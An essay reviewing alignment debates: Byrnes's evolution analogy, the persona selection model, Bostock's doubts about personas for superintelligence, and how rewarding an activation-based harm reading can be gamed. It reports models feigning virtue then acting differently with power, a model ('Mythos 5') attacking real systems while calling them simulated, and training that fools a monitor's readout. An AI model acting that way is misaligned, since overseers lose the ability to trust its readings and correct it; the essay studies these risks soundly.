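Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews both sides and finds the analogy between evolution and AI training loose, because developers train a network directly, while evolution designed a brain that then learns on its own. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives people their drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, and comes back in 2025. She finds that people have created options that did not exist when she tested them, such as ice cream, video games and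 drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Byrnes argues that an AI that keeps having ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them would also create options its developers had not tested, and could go through one ontological crisis after another.

The optimistic reply, which Byrnes takes from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, is that preferences generalize further than abilities. Byrnes, for example, firmly opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. An AI that had learned what people want could likewise apply this to things nobody yet knows how to do, and could ask when unsure. Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, which no sensible developer would do.

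This reply works well for plagues but less well for another of Byrnes's examples, in which people replace their DNA with a different molecule that can't get cancer. Ev wanted people to pass on their genes, but nothing she decided 100,000 years ago determines whether replacing their DNA counts. Byrnes grants that close supervision would help, since people could say what they think of each new option as it appears, but he is still mostly pessimistic. Developers partly control how often an AI will act before anyone has considered the options, so the evolutionary analogy can't settle how often that will happen.

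A more recent version of the dispute concerns character. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that training will tend to reuse the mechanisms for simulating characters, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They note in support that sparse autoencoders fitted to a model before post-training typically still work afterwards. If this reuse continued in later systems, dangerous behaviour would have recognisable causes such as ambition or resentment, and researchers would still be able to find them with present interpretability tools.

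Bostock, in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), accepts the model for present systems but argues that it fails for superintelligence. The training data contain no superintelligent beings, so the network would have to work out how the Assistant would judge matters no person has ever thought about. It would do so while being trained on mathematics and coding rewards, which is nothing like how people grow up. Bostock proposes a mechanism in the comments. If a network's attempts at a problem range from the level of a person with an IQ of 120 to that of one with an IQ of 200, the circuits that imitate people are most active in the weaker attempts, because hardly anything in the training data resembles the best ones. Rewarding the best attempts gradually shifts weight to circuits that have little to do with people.

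One commenter objected that fiction is full of benevolent superintelligences, such as those in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Bostock answered that a human wrote those novels, so a network that learns from them learns how a human imagines a superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. That is true, and it makes human enhancement look riskier, but it doesn't make AI look safer.

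The best case against Bostock comes from a commenter called Fiora, who thinks a model would never have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. Training changes a network a little at a time, so she thinks the motives it has built up "are mostly going to persist". She expects rewards for mathematics and coding to mainly strengthen problem-solving and traits like diligence, and says developers can keep mixing in training on character. But if a model had learned to display virtue without caring about it, that would persist too, and the model might behave quite differently once it had real power. She also worries that rewarding relentless focus could make a model act like the single-minded AIs of fiction.

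Another reply to Bostock is that reinforcement learning only selects among answers the Assistant could have given anyway, which limits how much it can change the model. This limit is very loose. Choosing one of 16 attempts at a problem supplies at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of selection, so a run with a million problems could supply up to four million bits, enough to specify a very different character.

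Some commenters think a superintelligence would keep its trained character but reinterpret it. One imagines a good person who believes that goodness means serving God according to the Bible. After losing this faith, the person decides that goodness was really about caring for beings with experiences, and stops thinking it right to persecute gay people. The person's church would regard this as a failure of moral training. Fiora replied that training builds an interpretation into a network's weights, so the network doesn't review its training data and choose one. This seems right about training, but agents also reason while they work. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining that they were simulated, so even an agent that isn't superintelligent can set a rule aside by changing its account of the facts.

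Those who expect gradual change also have a practical argument. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". This depends on developers noticing failures. Suppose there are 50 generations of models between now and superintelligence, each with a 1% chance of losing something important. Without repairs, the chance of getting through all 50 intact is about 61%. If developers catch and repair nine failures in ten, it rises to 95%.

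One of these steps differs from the others because developers may be unable to repair a failure after it. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* restates the book's argument that developers have to align an AI before it could kill everyone, and that the alignment must then hold under conditions they could never test. A good record with earlier models and a high opinion of current ones do not remove this worry. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* expresses a "quite positive" view of the alignment of current models but great worry about later ones. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' plans might work, but according to Reed (2026), he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work after the step from human-level to superintelligent AI.

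It may help to extrapolate less far. A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* suggested aiming only for AI models that can be trusted to do safety research at about human level, since the training data contain characters like that, and leaving the problem of superintelligence to them. Evidence from current models is much more relevant to that goal. Bostock doubts that these models would be free to conclude that the work should stop, because he expects developers to retrain any model that refused to do it.

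### When the direction becomes a target

Most measurements of stability come from models whose training did not use the direction being measured, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a developer used that direction as a reward.

In an ordinary model, a harm reading taken along a direction in the activations may match the model's conduct because training does nothing to separate the two. Once training rewards a good reading, it reinforces any change that improves the reading. Better conduct would improve it, but so might a change in the activations that leaves conduct the same, or a change in wording that affects only the reading. Training favours whichever change is easiest to reach. The direction's past stability is not evidence of which that will be, because earlier training didn't reward the alternatives.

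Byrnes sees the same drift in human culture. Sweetness was once a good sign of nourishing food. As people became able to make whatever they liked, they made ice cream, which triggers the taste more strongly than fruit does.

A developer can create this pressure without using the direction in a reward. Someone who tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best reading selects partly for good conduct and partly for errors in the readout, and each further round of selection increases both. Even when the reading comes from a frozen copy of the model, as in the penalty for search training, the trained model can learn to write text that produces a wrong reading in the copy. To find out whether a rewarded direction still represents what it did before, researchers have to train models on that reward and check their conduct with a measure not used in training.
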